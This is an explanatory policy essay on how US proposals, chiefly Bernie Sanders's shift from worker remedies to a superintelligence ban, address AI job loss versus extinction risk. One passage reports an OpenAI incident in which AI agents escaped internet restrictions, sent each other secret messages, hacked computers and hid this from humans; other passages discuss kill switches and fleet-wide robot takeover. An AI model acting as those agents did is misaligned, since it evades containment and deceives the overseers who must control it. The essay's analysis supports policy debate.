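The actions of legislators and funders after the 2023 statement are more relevant to Buolamwini's complaint. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities. But at the British government's AI summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extinction. The organisers said other international meetings were already dealing with present harms.

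In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's own organisation $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The second grant may have been in preparation long before the statement, though, and nobody knows how much the foundation would have given without the statement. The effect on news coverage is even harder to judge, because an extra article about extinction might replace one about AI and jobs or one about an unrelated subject, such as football.

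### Are people more likely to act over jobs?

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that campaigners should talk less about extinction because it doesn't move people to act. It gives three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find extinction hard to relate to their own lives.

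In a test of messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper also uses surveys from five countries to identify two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", who seem especially receptive to messages about everyday harms and more likely to take civic action. The hope is that enough worry about everyday harms would create "policy demand" for rules that reduce AI's risks more generally.

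People who respond well to a message may not turn up to a meeting, so the test is only modest evidence about what people will do. The bigger problem is that a successful campaign about jobs may produce only a jobs policy, such as retraining grants, which would do nothing about a misaligned model.

Local worries can have wider effects. In the November 2026 elections, American voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Whatever each voter's reasons, restrictions like these make it harder to build the computing power that more capable AI needs, though they may just move construction to another county.

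### How Sanders moved from a shorter week to a ban

The article Sanders wrote for Fox News in October 2025 is about who gains from AI and robotics. He pointed out that Amazon already had more than a million warehouse robots, and that Foxconn, which assembles Apple products, had replaced 60,000 workers at one Chinese factory in 2016. He proposed five remedies:

- a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay
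- letting workers elect at least 45% of the board at large corporations
- giving workers at least 20% of their company's stock
- more employee-owned businesses
- a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the money going to workers who have been harmed

These remedies assume that companies will keep building more capable AI and that humans will stay in charge of it. The article doesn't mention extinction. It comes closest when Sanders suggests that AI will "redefine what it means to be human".

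Sanders changed his emphasis in stages. In December 2025 he called for a halt to data centre construction because of AI's effects on employment and children's development (Davidson, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). By May 2026 he wanted American and Chinese scientists to agree on "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urging them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (Washington Examiner, *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*, 2026).

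*Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) relied heavily on a recent incident at OpenAI and did not mention jobs. By Sanders's account, the company gave AI agents extremely difficult tasks and tried to keep them off the internet, but more than 1,000 of them got online. They exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, broke into another company's computers and then into OpenAI's, and never told a human. Sanders quoted Ajeya Cotra, who said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

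In his Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders again raised "the possible loss of many millions of jobs" (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), and he also spoke about privacy, democracy and children. But according to Giella, his greatest fear was that AI could "escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity". He admitted that he was not an expert and that the fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". He called for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

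Sanders seems to have added a concern rather than replaced one. In June 2026 he proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies and use it to pay Americans $1,000 a year. He also published another article that year about AI replacing workers, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*. He is due to chair the Senate committee that deals with labour when Democrats take control of Congress in January, while his ban has been before the Commerce Committee since September. The two subjects therefore won't have to share one committee's hearings, but they will still compete for his colleagues' time and votes.

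The remedies he proposed changed more than his list of fears. In October 2025 he wanted workers to get a fair share of what AI produces, but in December 2026 he wanted companies to stop making AI more capable.

### Objections to the ban

Sanders and Texas congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. As Cappelletti describes it, the act would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

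Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the act. The act also bans any system with a "precursor" characteristic, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of the six characteristics it lists are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Casar and Sanders said in their press release that current models can do both. Read literally, the act would therefore outlaw the leading companies' current models, and it forbids people to develop, deploy, possess or fund such systems.

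This criticism of the drafting seems fair. The sponsors have described their halt on advanced AI as a temporary pause, but the ban on precursors has no time limit, so they could not easily defend it by replying that they want to stop advanced AI anyway. A system with one precursor characteristic may also be far from able to disempower anyone.

Reason also objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that the act bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. The objection about harm is much less convincing, because nobody could recall an AI system after it had killed everyone. Waiting for harm would be a sensible rule for household appliances, where a few accidents can show which model to recall.

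Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The bill would need to define the term clearly, because the existing act uses it once and never defines it. AI already does a lot of research at AI companies, so a useful law would have to set a limit on how much AI may do.

The act has another gap, which Reason doesn't mention. The act is meant to identify single systems capable of disempowering humanity, so it could miss *gradual disempowerment*, in which thousands of ordinary systems replace people even though none of them could disempower humanity alone.

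Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Democratic majorities will make a vote easier to get, but Trump could still veto the bill.

### Which measures help with which concern?

| Measure | Effect on job loss | Effect on the risk to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Income support | Replaces some lost wages | None directly |
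| Retraining | Helps while people still do some jobs better than machines | None |
| 32-hour week | Shares out the remaining work, but may encourage automation | None |
| Tax on automation | Saves some jobs and can pay for others | Small, unless the tax is high enough to slow AI development |
| Wider ownership | Shares the profits | Depends on how the owners vote |
| Limits on training | Delay future job losses | Buy time for safety work |
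| Outside testing | Almost none | Finds some dangerous systems before release |
| Power to halt development | Almost none unless used | Stops a project if someone notices the danger in time |
| Halt to data centre construction | Delays future job losses | Slows the growth of computing power |

Even people who worry about jobs disagree about income support. A payment of $1,000 a year would replace only 2.5% of a $40,000 salary. Casar, writing in The American Prospect, doesn't want people to accept mass unemployment because they have a basic income. He would tax AI and spend the money on jobs such as caring for old people, repairing infrastructure and teaching children. Like retraining, this works only while people are still worth employing for something, although a government can choose to employ a human carer even if a robot would be cheaper.

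Casar also argues that the tax system favours machines, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on robots. American employers pay 7.65% on most wages. If a worker earns $20 an hour, the total is

$20 × 1.0765 ≈ $21.53.

Removing that advantage would change an employer's decision only when the machine costs between $20 and $21.53 an hour. It wouldn't save a job that a robot can do for $5 an hour, but it would discourage the use of machines that are barely cheaper than people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo's work suggests are the worst kind for workers.

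A 32-hour week has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Paying the same weekly wage for 32 hours instead of 40 raises the cost of each hour by 25%, from $20 to $25 in this example. Unless workers produced 25% more per hour, employers would have more reason to automate. Sanders argues that AI will raise productivity enough to pay for the shorter week. It might, but much of that productivity would come from the machines. The shorter week also wouldn't reduce the threat that a misaligned AI system poses to human survival. Redlines agreed between American and Chinese scientists might prevent a disaster, but they wouldn't protect lorry drivers' jobs.

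Wider ownership could help with both concerns. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said his plan for a public stake would help Americans "control the future of AI" as well as share its wealth. If the government's shares carried votes, it could use them to oppose a dangerous project. But if millions of people received cheques that depended on AI companies' profits, politicians would find it harder to pause AI, because a pause would shrink the cheques.

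Limits on AI training protect workers less than they might expect, because a pause on developing better AI agents would leave employers free to use the ones they already have. A pause would reduce the risk to human survival mainly if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

Testing before release also misses whatever a model does inside the company that built it. The Sanders–Casar ban covers internal use, which is one of its strengths. According to Giella, several lawmakers have introduced bills requiring an emergency "kill switch" for advanced systems. A switch is worth having, but someone has to notice the danger and be willing to press it. That becomes harder once hospitals and power stations rely on the same system.

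The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is the measure most deliberately designed to address both concerns. It would stop data center construction until strong national safeguards were in place, including rules to stop companies from releasing harmful products (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders says the delay would give people time to make AI safe and to make sure its economic gains reach everyone.

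A moratorium on new data centres would slow AI down without stopping it. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation AI needs to a third each year, the same computers could do the equivalent of nine times as much after two years. Companies could also build in other countries. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley and appeared alongside Sanders at Stanford University, rejected a complete moratorium and preferred to steer the industry's growth with standards for renewable energy and water use, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford speech warns of AI tsunami*. Those standards might reduce the harm data centres do to their surroundings, but they would do little to prevent job loss or extinction.

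### Do any of these proposals deal with robots?

Despite its name, the robot tax could apply to software as well as robots. Sanders aims it at large corporations that replace workers with "new technologies", which could include an accounting program or a robotic arm. Casar likewise wants to tax AI in general and uses a robot as his example. The ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do, whether or not it has a body. A humanoid robot that could pack every box in a warehouse but was poor at AI research and hacking might therefore be legal.

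Robots need some rules of their own. The main provisions of Sanders's proposals don't limit how many general-purpose robots a company can put to work, or who can send a software update to a million of them at once. A rule that no single update could reach the whole fleet would make a mass takeover of robots much harder, though it wouldn't protect anyone's job. Limits on robot numbers could help with both concerns, because they would slow the loss of manual work and keep AI dependent on human labour for longer. They would also make goods more expensive and leave people doing dangerous jobs that a machine could do. China makes nearly all the world's humanoids, so an American law could restrict their use in the United States but would have little direct effect on how many exist.
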